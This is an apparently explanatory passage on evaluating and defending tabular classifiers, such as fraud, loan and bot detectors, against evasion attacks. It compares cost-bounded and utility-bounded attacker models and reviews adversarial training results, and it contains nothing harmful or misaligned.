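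Nassiri and colleagues used records of network traffic to test two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, as well as XGBoost, a standard program for gradient-boosted trees. The attacker could move every feature by up to a fixed number of standard deviations, from 0.05 to 0.50. The control moved each feature by a random amount within the same limit. For both the attack and the control, the researchers counted how often the predicted label changed, using only records that the model had classified correctly.

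The table shows the attack's success rate minus that of random noise, in percentage points, for TabICL.

| Dataset | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.1 | 51.4 |

At the higher limit, random noise fooled TabICL on CIC-IDS2017 almost as often as the attack did. On N-BaIoT, the attack fooled TabICL much more often than noise did. The gap for XGBoost on N-BaIoT was between these two at the higher limit, where the attack succeeded on 64.7% of records and random noise on 26.1%.

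If random changes succeed almost as often as a search, the result doesn't show that the search caused the success or that one attack method is better than another. The model still isn't safe, because an attacker who can skip the search can evade it more easily. The small difference may also mean that the limit is too generous. Nassiri and colleagues suggest that 0.50 may be unrealistic for some network features, and they didn't check whether anyone could send traffic that matches the altered records.

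The same control is easy to run with prices. In the card example, four of the seven combinations of changes include a new card, the only change T4 needs to get through. If the other changes do no harm, a fraudster with $30 who picked a combination at random would get T4 through 57% of the time.

### What an evaluation should report

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together: how well the detector ranks fraudulent records above genuine ones before and after the attack, how many altered records are valid, and how many valid attacks succeed. For attackers with budgets or margins, an evaluation should also include:

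- the starting examples it counts, and the classifier's accuracy on them before the attack
- the features the attacker can change, with their prices, and the source of the gain
- success rates over a range of budgets and margins, with the share of targets worth attacking at each margin
- the attacker's total profit and the total value lost, alongside any averages
- the search method, with results from a more thorough search and from random changes at the same budget

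Most of this becomes unnecessary if the evaluator publishes the gain and the minimum evasion cost for every starting example. A bank could then apply its own budget or margin, and a social network that values a follower at ten cents could use that figure instead of the assumed dollar. If the prices of the changes differ from those assumed, someone has to run the search again, because the cheapest evasion may change. If the attacker can alter the gain, the evaluator should also publish the highest utility available from each starting example.

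## Whether a defence against one attacker stops the other

Adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion, trains a classifier on attacked versions of its training examples. For each example, the defender looks for the change within a simulated attacker's cost budget that most misleads the current classifier, then adjusts the classifier to give the right label anyway. The defender has to set this budget before training.

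Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers against both kinds of attacker. We can write the two versions as one problem:

choose θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of
max ℓ(f(x′), y) over feasible x′, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B(x)

Here θ stands for the numbers in the classifier that training adjusts, and B(x) is the simulated attacker's budget for example x. For a cost-bounded attacker, B(x) is ε for every example. For a utility-bounded attacker, it is max(g(x) − τ, 0), the per-example budget derived earlier with a minimum of zero. With a margin of $50, the defender trains on T4 with up to $217 of changes and on T3 with up to $10. The defender leaves T1 and T2 unchanged because no attacker with that margin would change them.

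Training accounts for everything a real attacker can do if B(x) is at least as high as that attacker's limit on every example. Training for a $30 budget therefore also prepares the classifier for a $10 budget, and training for a $50 margin also prepares it for a $100 margin. Whether training against one kind of attacker prepares the classifier for the other depends on the sizes of the budgets and on what they can buy.

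### Making the training affordable

The graph search described earlier is too slow to use in training. At one second per record, attacking 100,000 records once would take about 28 hours, and Kireev and colleagues went through their data 400 times when training on card fraud. They instead used projected gradient descent, with 20 steps per example. This method needs continuous features, so they let the simulated attacker make partial changes that no real attacker could make.

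For a categorical feature, they use one-hot encoding and charge half the L1 distance times the price of the cheapest change to that feature. Switching from Visa (1, 0) to MasterCard (0, 1) is a distance of 2, so it costs the full $20. Moving to (0.5, 0.5), which matches no real card type, is a distance of 1 and costs $10. If new email domains cost between $0.02 and $6, the simulated attacker pays $0.02 for any of them.

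Each numeric feature has a price per unit, which can differ for increases and decreases. Credit scores need an extra step because the cost of raising a score depends on where it starts. Kireev and colleagues replace the score with log₂(1 − score), which falls by 1 with each $10,000 credit-score deal. For example, a deal that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers this value from −1 to −2.

These simplified prices are never higher than the real ones, so every change that a real attacker can afford remains affordable in training. They also make the set of affordable changes convex. This set is called a weighted L1 ball, because its limit applies to the sum of the changes, each weighted by its price. If a gradient step goes over budget, the program projects it back onto this ball:

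δᵢ* = sign(δᵢ) × max(|δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0)

Here δᵢ is the proposed change to feature i, wᵢ is its price per unit, and λ is the number that makes the total cost equal the budget. Suppose feature A costs $1 per unit and feature B costs $2, and a step has raised A by 5 and B by 4, for a total of $13. If the budget is $6, λ is 1.4, so the program cuts A's increase to 3.6 and B's to 1.2, reducing B's by more because B costs more per unit.

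The disadvantage is that the classifier also learns to resist impossible attacks. A real card fraudster has the same options with a budget of $1, $3 or $10, because none is enough to buy a new card. Ideal training would therefore give the same classifier for all three budgets. The trained classifiers had test accuracies of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.69 respectively. Some of this drop may be chance, but a likely cause is that the simulated attacker could buy 5%, 15% or 50% of a new card.

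The published equations also don't keep the one-hot columns between 0 and 1. If the program follows them exactly, an attack with a $30 budget could push a device-type column as high as 60 in 20 steps.

### What a defence has to beat

Kireev and colleagues defended only TabNet, because their training method needs a classifier with a gradient. They compared the defended classifiers with two baselines, an undefended classifier and a masked classifier, in which they set every feature that the attacker can change to zero in both training and testing. Changing those features can't affect the masked classifier, so a defended classifier is useful only if it is more accurate than the masked one and harder to evade than the undefended one.

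| Dataset | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy with masking | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
| IEEECIS | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| HomeCredit | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

On TwitterBot, masking stops the attacks and lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This left no room for a better defence, so Kireev and colleagues dropped the dataset from this part of the study. On HomeCredit, the loan dataset, however, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, and a classifier that ignores all 28 is only slightly better than guessing.

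On IEEECIS, the card-fraud dataset, a fraudster with $20.30 can change all three features to any combination. If the classifier would approve a given payment with at least one combination, the fraudster will use it. Against such fraudsters, no classifier can do better than masking, which ignores the three features. An adversarially trained classifier can improve on masking only if some attackers can't afford a new card or don't think it's worth buying.

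### The four pairings

Kireev and colleagues tested each type of training against each type of attack.

| Training | Attack | IEEECIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-bounded | Cost-bounded | Substantial success and profit only for attackers who spend more than the training budget | The same |
| Utility-bounded | Utility-bounded | Success only at margins below the training margin | Lower success and profit, but incomplete protection in some settings |
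| Utility-bounded | Cost-bounded | Some protection | More protection, even with a high training margin |
| Cost-bounded | Utility-bounded | More protection as the training budget rises, at a high cost in accuracy | Little protection, and higher attacker profit in one setting |

The matched defences worked when the defender had estimated the attacker's limits well. An attacker with $1,000 still made a large profit when the defender had trained for a $10 budget. On HomeCredit, training for margins below $500,000 did not fully stop attackers who wanted more than the training margin, although in theory it should have.

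Utility-bounded training also reduced the success of cost-bounded attacks on both datasets, and a lower training margin gave more protection. On HomeCredit, Kireev and colleagues report that even a $1 million margin reduced attack success by 40% without affecting accuracy. This is surprising, because only loans above $1 million have a training budget at that margin, and their cost-bounded attacks earned an average of $400,000 to $600,000, which suggests that most loans were smaller. The classifier may have learned something from the largest loans that also protected the others, or the attack may have missed evasions because its search was limited to 100 iterations on HomeCredit, compared with 100,000 on IEEECIS.

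Cost-bounded training helped against utility-bounded attackers on IEEECIS. On HomeCredit it made little difference, and with a training budget of $4,000 it could increase the attacker's profit.

### Why cost-bounded training failed on the loans

Kireev and colleagues say the difference arises because cost-bounded training treats every example as equally important. Suppose two detectors each handle a $12 payment and a $267 payment. Evading the first detector costs $25 on either payment. Evading the second costs $5 on the smaller payment and $300 on the larger.

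An attacker with a $10 budget can't evade the first detector, but can get the $12 payment past the second. A breakeven attacker makes $242 from the first detector, all from the larger payment, and only $7 from the second. If making a classifier harder to evade on some examples makes it easier to evade on others, protecting all examples equally could leave the most valuable ones exposed.

This is an interpretation, because the experiments don't show which loans became easier or harder to attack. To test it, someone could compare the minimum evasion costs of large and small loans before and after each type of training.

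A simpler explanation is the difference in budgets. A utility-bounded attacker who wants $300,000 from a $500,000 loan can spend up to $200,000, which is 50 times the $4,000 training budget. The cost-bounded attackers on HomeCredit had at most $10,000, so training for a $300,000 margin covers every attack they could afford on a loan of at least $310,000. Very few of the utility-bounded attacker's options are covered by training for a $4,000 budget. On IEEECIS, where $30 is enough to pay for every possible change, cost-bounded training did protect against utility-bounded attackers.

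The HomeCredit comparison thus changes both how much the simulated attacker can spend overall and how that spending varies between loans. A fairer test would give the simulated attacker the same average budget for both defences, but Kireev and colleagues don't report one.

The loan prices also suggest how training could have increased the attacker's profit. Kireev and colleagues give fixed prices for 25 features, from $0.10 for the weekday of the application to $1,000 for education, which could be changed with a forged diploma. Changing all 25 costs $4,340.50. Training against $4,000 of changes therefore encourages a classifier to rely less on these features and more on income and credit scores. The trained classifier's accuracy was 0.63, well above the masked classifier's 0.556, so it was probably still using some features that an attacker could change. The simulated attacker's $4,000 would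 cover less than half of one credit-score deal, while the real attacker could spend $200,000 on 20 deals. If the classifier had come to depend on credit scores, each deal would have helped the attacker more than before.

The increase could also come from the way they averaged profit, since the average per successful attack can rise when a detector improves.

### What the protection costs in accuracy

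The table gives the test accuracy of each trained classifier, from the weakest defence to the strongest. The undefended classifiers in these experiments had accuracies of 0.77 on IEEECIS and 0.68 on HomeCredit. (The first is slightly higher than the 0.755 in the baseline table, a difference that Kireev and colleagues don't explain.)

| Dataset | Cost-bounded training: budget and accuracy | Utility-bounded training: margin and accuracy |
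|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | $1: 0.73; $3: 0.72; $10: 0.69; $30: 0.66 | $500: 0.75; $200: 0.73; $100: 0.70; $50: 0.69; $20: 0.69; $10: 0.66; $0: 0.68 |
| HomeCredit | $10: 0.68; $100: 0.67; $300: 0.67; $1,000: 0.67; $4,000: 0.63 | $1 million: 0.68; $800,000: 0.66; $600,000: 0.61; $400,000: 0.60; $300,000: 0.57 |

Kireev and colleagues reject cost-bounded training at $30 on IEEECIS because masking the three features gives higher accuracy, at 0.685. The same objection applies to utility-bounded training at margins of $0 and $10, and the classifiers trained at $20 and $50 are barely more accurate than the masked one. In their conference slides, they describe the defences for margins of $0 to $50 as the strongest. A bank that wanted that much protection could mask the three features and get about the same accuracy without adversarial training. The defences trained for margins of $100 or more are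 more accurate but leave some profitable attacks open.

A bank might also have to give up a better classifier to use this training. Undefended gradient-boosted trees reached 0.83 on the card data, compared with 0.77 for TabNet, but they have no useful gradient to train against. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem, since methods other than deep networks are widely used on tabular data.

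The loss of accuracy need not be so large. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) reports that, in fraud detection, its method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack. These figures may not measure the same thing as the accuracies above.

### Which training to choose when the attacker is unknown

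Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective. At the same accuracy, it consistently left utility-bounded attackers with less profit than cost-bounded training did. They describe the two methods as comparable against cost-bounded attackers.

The caption to their accuracy plots is more qualified, stating that cost-bounded training did better against attackers with small budgets and utility-bounded training did better against those with the largest. A defender who expects many attackers with small budgets therefore has a reason to choose cost-bounded training.

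Some details of the experiments are also unclear. The list of training settings for HomeCredit omits the $4,000 budget at which the attacker's profit rose and the $1 million margin that reduced attacks without lowering accuracy. The list includes a $10,000 budget, but the plots show no classifier trained with it. That classifier would have helped check whether cost-bounded training keeps failing as its budget grows.

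Kireev and colleagues describe their prices as hypothetical, and different prices could change the results. If a new payment card cost $0.50 instead of $20, a fraudster with $1 could change all three features. The defence trained for a $1 budget, which kept an accuracy of 0.73, would then have the same problem as the one trained for $30. They call this dependence on correct estimates the main limitation of their work.

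### When the fraudster can change the amount

The utility-bounded defence also assumes that the attacker can't change the gain. To see how much this matters, Kireev and colleagues tested the defended IEEECIS classifiers against a utility-bounded attacker who could raise the payment amount at a cost of $1 per extra dollar.

Both types of training still protected better than no defence. With cost-bounded training, the results followed the same pattern as before. But with utility-bounded training, some classifiers trained for a high margin resisted attacks better than classifiers trained for a low one, even though a high margin should have given weaker protection.

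Kireev and colleagues suggest that the fixed-gain assumption caused this. The explanation is plausible because the gain determines the training budget in utility-bounded training but not in cost-bounded training. The attacker could also disguise a payment at no net cost by raising its amount, and neither type of training had included such changes.

A defender could try to include them in utility-bounded training. If the gain is the payment amount, it is a linear function of the record, so the constraint c(x, x′) ≤ g(x′) − τ still defines a convex set under the simplified prices. The same kind of training should then be possible with a different projection step.

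### Weighting mistakes by harm

A defender can also account for value by changing how much each mistake counts in training. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, did this for image classifiers. They use a matrix whose entries give the harm to the defender when an attacker makes one class look like another. They call this harm a cost, but it is unrelated to what the attacker spends. Every attacker can change an image by the same distance.

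Their training penalises each mistake that the defender can't rule out, in proportion to its harm. The defender rules out a mistake by proving that no change within the allowed distance can cause it. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists, so their error rates are upper limits on how often attacks could succeed.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one task, the only harmful mistake was to read another digit as a 1. With standard robust training, they could not rule out this mistake for 198 test images. With their training, the number fell to 12, and the error rate on unaltered images barely changed (3.39% to 3.29%). When half of all possible confusions were harmful, the improvement was smaller. For attacks that started from an odd digit, for example, the share of images without a guarantee fell from 14.45% to 9.97%.

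Another task is loosely modelled on cheque forgery, where the attacker gains by turning small digits into larger ones. The harm is the square of the difference between the digits, so changing a 1 to a 9 counts 64 times as much as changing a 1 to a 2. The average harm that the researchers couldn't rule out fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

In fraud detection, the defender could use this matrix to ignore attacks that make genuine payments look fraudulent. Kireev and colleagues' published algorithm appears to attack every training example, including genuine payments, which might reduce accuracy for no benefit. But the defender can't use the matrix to distinguish T2 from T4, because both are frauds the attacker wants to pass as genuine. That would require a weight for each example, such as the payment amount.

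Weighting by amount would still differ from utility-bounded training, because it would make a mistake on T4 count about 22 times as much as one on T2 but simulate the same attacks on both. Utility-bounded training gives the attacker more to spend on T4 and counts the two mistakes equally. A bank that wants to reduce its losses could use both methods.

### Training for what the attacker wants

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) studies what happens when the defender is right or wrong about an attacker's aims. In its model, an attacker gains 1 if the classifier gives one of the wrong labels the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. For example, someone disrupting traffic may benefit more if a stop sign is classified as a yield sign than from other mistakes. As in Zhang and Evans's work, all attackers can change an image by the same distance.

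The defender lists the attacker aims that seem plausible and trains the model against the worst of them. If the list includes every possible aim, this is ordinary adversarial training. The table shows one set of results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The targeted training assumes that the attacker wants to make the model mistake an animal for a vehicle or the reverse.

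| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy when the attacker wants an animal–vehicle confusion | Accuracy when the attacker wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Targeted | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

If the defender is right about the attacker's aim, targeted training gives 6 percentage points more accuracy under attack than adversarial training. If the attacker will accept any mistake, it gives 12.1 points less, but still provides considerable protection compared with ordinary training.

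Ehrenberg and colleagues also found that adversarial training protected against mistakes the attacker didn't want, while more of the attacks the attacker did want succeeded. This resembles the claim that protecting all loans equally leaves the valuable ones exposed. However, their experiment assigns different values to different labels, and all images with the same true label are worth the same, so it makes the claim about loans more plausible without testing it.

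Mixing attacks with other aims into the training was meant to reduce the risk of guessing the attacker's aim wrong. When the original guess was right, this training still did better than adversarial training, even with 80% of it devoted to the mixture. But against the worst attacker it had not planned for, even training entirely on the mixture gave less protection than adversarial training.

A defender who is unsure whether to expect a cost-bounded or a utility-bounded attacker could instead train against the worse of the two on each example, with a budget of

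B(x) = max(ε, g(x) − τ)

With ε = $25 and τ = $0, this gives $25 for T2 and $267 for T4, so it covers both attackers. It would probably reduce accuracy more than either defence alone. On the card data, it would add no protection beyond a $25 budget for every payment, which already pays for all three changes. On the loan data, it would mainly add protection for loans too small to interest the utility-bounded attacker.

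## Which attackers each formulation describes

Training against both kinds of attacker is likely to reduce accuracy, so it helps to know which kind to expect. A defender can usually tell from the attacker's motive, how much the targets vary in value, the limit on the attacker's spending, and how well anyone can estimate the attacker's gain.

Which model fits depends mostly on the attacker's motive. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that someone who breaks into a celebrity's account for attention has succeeded as soon as they are in. A thief still has to turn that access into money, and should attack only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The utility-bounded model suits the thief. The attention-seeker's gain isn't in dollars, so the defender can't subtract the cost from it and has to assume a budget instead, as in the cost-bounded model.

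If every target is worth the same, the two models are equivalent and the defender can use whichever is easier to estimate. If values vary, the choice depends on what limits the attacker's spending. An attacker with only $30 can't spend more, even on a target worth $900, so the cost-bounded model applies. The utility-bounded model describes an attacker with plenty of cash, who stops when the evasion would cost more than it brings in.

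The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact gain, because an upper bound is enough for a cautious defence. If the defender doesn't have an upper bound, they have to use a budget instead, whatever the attacker wants.

The table applies these questions to five kinds of attack.

| Attack | Wants money? | Do targets vary in value? | Usual limit | Can the defender estimate the gain? | Model to start with |
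|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Yes | Yes | Profit | Yes, at most the transaction amount | Utility-bounded |
| Loan applications | Yes | Yes | Profit, and cash until the lender pays | Only a ceiling, the loan size | Utility-bounded, with a cap on spending |
| Bot accounts | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on the operator | Poorly, unless accounts have a market price | Cost-bounded, or utility-bounded if there is a price |
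| Spam | Yes | Hardly | Profit | Roughly, from average revenue | Either |
| Political sabotage | No | Yes, but not in dollars | Cash, time or skill | No | Cost-bounded |

For loans, the attacker's gain depends on whether the applicant means to repay. Someone who will default on a $400,000 loan gains up to $400,000. Someone who will repay it may gain only the $5,000 in extra interest that a worse loan would have cost. If each credit-score deal costs $10,000, the second applicant wouldn't buy even one. The lender can't tell the two apart from the form, so the loan size is a safe upper limit on the gain but often far too high.

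The market price of a bot account could be a better ceiling on an attacker's spending than the account's number of followers. Kireev and colleagues based their attacker's costs on darknet market prices for Twitter accounts with different characteristics. An operator who can buy a comparable account for $30 would have little reason to spend $500 disguising an old one, even one with 5,000 followers.

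A saboteur may also prefer some targets to others. The defender can allow for this by assuming a larger budget where a mistake would do more harm, without having to estimate the saboteur's gain. Kireev and colleagues suggest that their framework could apply to traffic signs, where some misreadings are much more dangerous than others. A defender might assume that a saboteur would spend up to $100 to hide a parking sign and up to $10,000 to hide a stop sign. The training method for utility-bounded attackers already allows a separate budget for each example.

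### Evidence on real attackers

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have obvious security weaknesses. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the economics of attacking people in bulk. A thief who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If the name opened one account in 10,000 and each of those yielded $1,000, it would be worth an average of 10 cents per person, so a thief who spent a dollar per person on research would lose money.

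In his later paper, Herley argues that costs limit attackers more than most security advice assumes. Defenders are commonly told to block every possible attack, because the attacker will keep trying until one works. Attackers can't do this to everyone, since with two billion people online, even two million attackers would have a thousand potential victims each. Herley also argues that if attacks cost nothing, spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

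Gains are also smaller than they look. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley thinks this explains why stolen bank logins reportedly sell for less than a cent per dollar in the account. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers sending a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

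These revenue figures are more than a decade old. Herley also treats tailored phishing emails as expensive because someone has to research each victim. Language models can now do much of this work, so more people may be worth attacking than when he wrote. The requirement to make a profit on average still holds.

Attackers also seem to use simpler methods than researchers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) report abundant evidence that real attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and they call for threat models that account for costs. They published screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages with their case studies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion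 detector. It argues that the most practical attacks are changes made without querying the model or knowing anything about it.

A defender's logs would not show that an attacker had computed gradients on a private copy of the detector, so the lack of evidence for such attacks is only weak evidence against them. But if most attackers do work without knowledge of the detector, the success rates from a search such as Universal Greedy are too high as forecasts, though still useful for finding weaknesses.

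None of this directly compares the two models, since a cheap, simple attack usually satisfies both a budget and a profit requirement. Herley argues for the profit requirement from economic reasoning and total revenues, not from observations of attackers turning down particular targets.

An attacker who wants money can still be limited by time, as in phishing. Allagan and colleagues cite research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% ended within 72 hours. A phisher with so little time can't wait several weeks for a website to build up a history, however profitable that would be, so a budget in hours describes this limit better than a margin in dollars.

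### One budget for many attacks

A cost-bounded attacker can spend the full budget on every attack. A thief with $40 in total has to choose between targets. Let gᵢ be the gain from target i and mᵢ its minimum evasion cost. With a total budget of B, the thief's problem is to

choose a set of targets to maximise Σ(gᵢ − mᵢ), subject to Σmᵢ ≤ B

Choosing the attacks with the greatest total gain within a budget is a knapsack problem, like that of a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. This formulation assumes that gains are fixed and that the attacker pays for each attack separately.

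With $40 in total, the thief in the card example should attack T1 and T4, which together cost $20.20 and earn $251.80. The thief can't add T3, because T3 and T4 alone would cost $40.20. A thief with $40 for each attack, or a breakeven thief with ample cash, would attack T3 as well.

A thief with a fixed budget can make less money by starting with the target that earns the most per dollar spent. T1 earns $24 per dollar, T4 earns $12.35 and T3 earns $1.97. A thief with exactly $20 who started with T1 would have $19.80 left, too little for the $20 card that T4 needs, and would make $4.80 instead of $247.

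This problem becomes small when there are many targets and each costs only a tiny part of the budget. If the thief works down the list until the next attack is too expensive, the result falls short of the best possible profit by less than the profit on that next attack. A thief with a large shared budget therefore behaves roughly like someone who requires a minimum rate of return:

(gᵢ − mᵢ) / mᵢ ≥ ρ

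where ρ is the return on the last attack that the thief can afford.

A minimum profit margin per attack doesn't capture a limit on total spending. Suppose one attack costs $200 and brings in $260, while 200 others each cost $1 and bring in $41. An attacker who requires a $50 margin would accept the first, which earns $60, and refuse the others, which earn $40 each. An attacker with only $200 to spend would choose the 200 smaller attacks instead and make $8,000.

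Sometimes an attacker can make only a limited number of attacks. A thief may have only two mules, or time for only two payments. If every attack uses the same amount of the scarce resource, the best plan is to take the most profitable targets. With room for two, the thief would take T4 and T3, as would a utility-bounded attacker with a margin of $39.80. In practice, the margin can represent the profit that the attacker would make elsewhere.

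Shared limits also affect how much a defence saves. If the bank blocked T4 completely, the thief with $40 would switch to T1 and T3, and the amount stolen would fall from $272 to $65. The bank would save $207, less than the $267 at stake in T4, because the thief would spend the freed money on T3.

A defender who can't estimate the shared budget can still plan for a breakeven attacker, who would accept every target the thief would choose under the same prices and gains. A defence that leaves no breakeven attack therefore also stops the thief, although the forecast of losses may be much too high.

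### Paying before knowing the outcome

Kireev and colleagues' attacker finds out whether an altered record evades the classifier before paying for the changes. A card thief usually has to buy the card first. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the thief should go ahead when

p·g − c ≥ τ

When the attacker knows that the attack will work, p is 1 and this is the ordinary utility constraint.

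A failed attempt may cost more than the changes themselves. The bank might block the account, for instance, or report the thief to the police. If L is the loss from being caught, and the thief is caught whenever the attack fails, the condition becomes

p·g − c − (1 − p)L ≥ τ

We can rearrange this to find the lowest chance of success that the thief would accept:

p ≥ (c + τ + L) / (g + L)

The table shows this chance for a breakeven thief, first with no penalty and then with a loss of $30 for each failure.

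| Transaction | Gain | Cost | Chance needed with no penalty | Chance needed with a $30 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | $5 | $0.20 | 4% | 86% |
| T2 | $12 | $20.10 | not worthwhile | not worthwhile |
| T3 | $60 | $20.20 | 34% | 56% |
| T4 | $267 | $20.00 | 7% | 17% |

The penalty matters most for small payments. Without it, T1 is worth trying even if it nearly always fails, but a thief who risks $30 to gain $5 has to be fairly confident of success.

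A detector can therefore deter an attack without stopping it every time. If failure carries no penalty, the bank has to stop about 93% of attempts to make T4 unprofitable. If each failure cost the thief more than $227, stopping half would be enough to make it unprofitable, though a saboteur with money to spare might still try.

Uncertainty can also come from the target. Herley considers an attacker for whom only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, but who needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among everyone else. For comparison, he cites figures for mammograms, which flag 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of only about 14.5. Many technically possible attacks will lose money because the attacker can't find the right victims.

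Herley suggests that defenders could make this harder with fake targets, such as empty online bank accounts. These reduce the attacker's average gain without changing the classifier.

### Paying a set-up cost

Some of the cost comes before the first attack, as when a card fraudster tests the detector with real transactions. Suppose the fraudster spends K working out how to evade the detector, then makes n successful attacks with an average utility of u. The whole operation breaks even when

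n × u ≥ K

In the five-transaction example, a breakeven fraudster makes an average of $97.20 per successful attack. If learning to beat the detector costs $2,000, the fraudster needs 21 successes at that average to recover the money. If the bank noticed the pattern and retrained its detector after 15 successes, the fraudster would lose $542. The speed of the bank's response is therefore part of its defence, though neither basic model includes it.

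The $2,000 set-up cost affects whether the fraudster starts. Once the money is spent, it is gone whatever happens next, so the fraudster behaves like any other breakeven attacker. T1 still earns $4.80 and T3 still earns $39.80, so both are worth attacking. Dividing the set-up cost by the 21 attacks and treating the result, about $95, as a margin on each attack would wrongly imply that the fraudster refuses both.

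This differs from the accomplice who takes $10 from every successful payment, because the fraudster can avoid that expense by skipping a payment.

Purchases that can be used in several attacks have a similar effect. If the card bought for T4 also works for T2, the fraudster needs only a new device type for T2, which costs $0.10. The fraudster then earns $11.90 from T2 instead of losing $8.10. Counting $20 for a card in every attack therefore overstates the costs of any fraudster who can reuse a card before the bank blocks it.

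*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, provides evidence that set-up costs influence real attackers. They studied attacks on software vulnerabilities, where writing a working exploit is a large initial expense. Their model predicts that an attacker who targets many computers will usually exploit only one vulnerability in each version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. They report that data on mass attacks, covering two million attack signatures, support these predictions.

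The same reasoning should apply to evasion attacks on a classifier, though they differ from software exploits. An attacker who has one way to evade a fraud detector has little reason to develop a second until the first stops working. Blocking the cheapest method may therefore achieve less than a defender hopes if the next one costs only slightly more to develop.

Set-up costs favour large-scale attacks. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the total cost, as with mass spam. He notes that even a small charge per message would remove this advantage. If a million messages cost $100 to set up and nothing to send, an average revenue of $0.001 per message gives a profit of $900. A charge of $0.001 per message would turn this into a loss of $100.

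### When the estimates are wrong

The defender will probably misjudge some of these quantities, but it is possible to choose errors that don't create new risks. Let ĉ, ĝ and τ̂ be the defender's estimates of the cost, gain and margin. The estimates are safe if, for every starting example x and feasible version x′,

ĉ(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′), ĝ(x′) ≥ g(x′) and τ̂ ≤ τ

Suppose a real attacker would accept x′, which means that g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ. Then

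ĝ(x′) − ĉ(x, x′) ≥ g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ ≥ τ̂

The attacker the defender assumed would therefore also accept x′. If the assumed attacker has no acceptable evasion against a classifier, neither does the real attacker. This holds whether or not the attacker can change the gain. Underestimating a cost-bounded attacker's costs is also safe, as long as the assumed budget is no lower than the true one.

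Errors in the cost and gain estimates can cancel out. If the defender overestimates every cost by $5 but also overestimates every gain by at least $5, the guarantee still holds.

A defender who knows roughly how large the errors could be can allow for them by lowering the margin. Suppose a new card might cost up to $5 less than estimated and a thief might gain up to $10 more. Together, these errors can raise the utility of an attack by at most $15, so training for a margin $15 lower than planned covers both.

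#### What caution costs

A safe estimate can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments of $60, half of them fraudulent. Of the 550 made with a suspicious type of card, 450 are fraudulent. Of the other 450, made with an ordinary type, 50 are fraudulent. If the bank refuses the suspicious type and accepts the ordinary one, it correctly refuses 450 payments and correctly accepts 400, so it is right about 850.

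Now suppose that a thief can switch to an ordinary card for $20, but keeps only 30% of the $60, or $18, after reselling the goods. Switching isn't worthwhile. If the bank assumes that the thief keeps the full $60, it will expect every thief to switch. To be sure that switching never helps, it has to treat both types of card the same. It then loses useful information and is right about only 500 payments, even though no thief would have switched.

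Kireev and colleagues' card-fraud results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a bank loses by overestimating an attacker's gains. Their detector was about 3 percentage points less accurate when trained for a $100 margin than for a $200 one. A bank that trained for the $200 margin but overestimated every gain by $100 would also lose about 3 points, because the simulated attacker would have the same budgets as with the $100 margin.

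#### When honest people respond too

Underestimating the cost of changing features can cause a different problem when people who deserve a positive decision also change theirs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a decision-maker who must choose a classifier once, before seeing how people react. Everyone wants to be accepted, and the decision-maker has to guess what it costs them to change.

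The school set its threshold at 149 books to admit only families who started with at least 100, assuming that books cost $10. If books cost $20, a family that values admission at $500 will buy no more than 24. Families who started with 100 to 124 books will then fall short of the threshold, and the school will reject children it meant to admit.

The low estimate kept out everyone the school wanted to reject. Its only mistakes were rejecting deserving families who needed to buy books to get in and couldn't afford enough of them. Erring low therefore protects against unwanted acceptances but can still reduce overall accuracy. In fraud detection, this matters less if genuine customers rarely change anything, and more if many try another card after a refusal.

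Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different costs in the class they study, there is some set of data on which a linear classifier that is perfect under one cost does no better than a coin toss under the other. They had to construct this data specially, so they also studied a more ordinary case with two equally common groups, each following a normal distribution. Let d be the distance from each group's average to the ideal boundary, and e the error in predicting how far people will move, both in standard deviations. The classifier's accuracy is

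½ [Φ(d − e) + Φ(d + e)]

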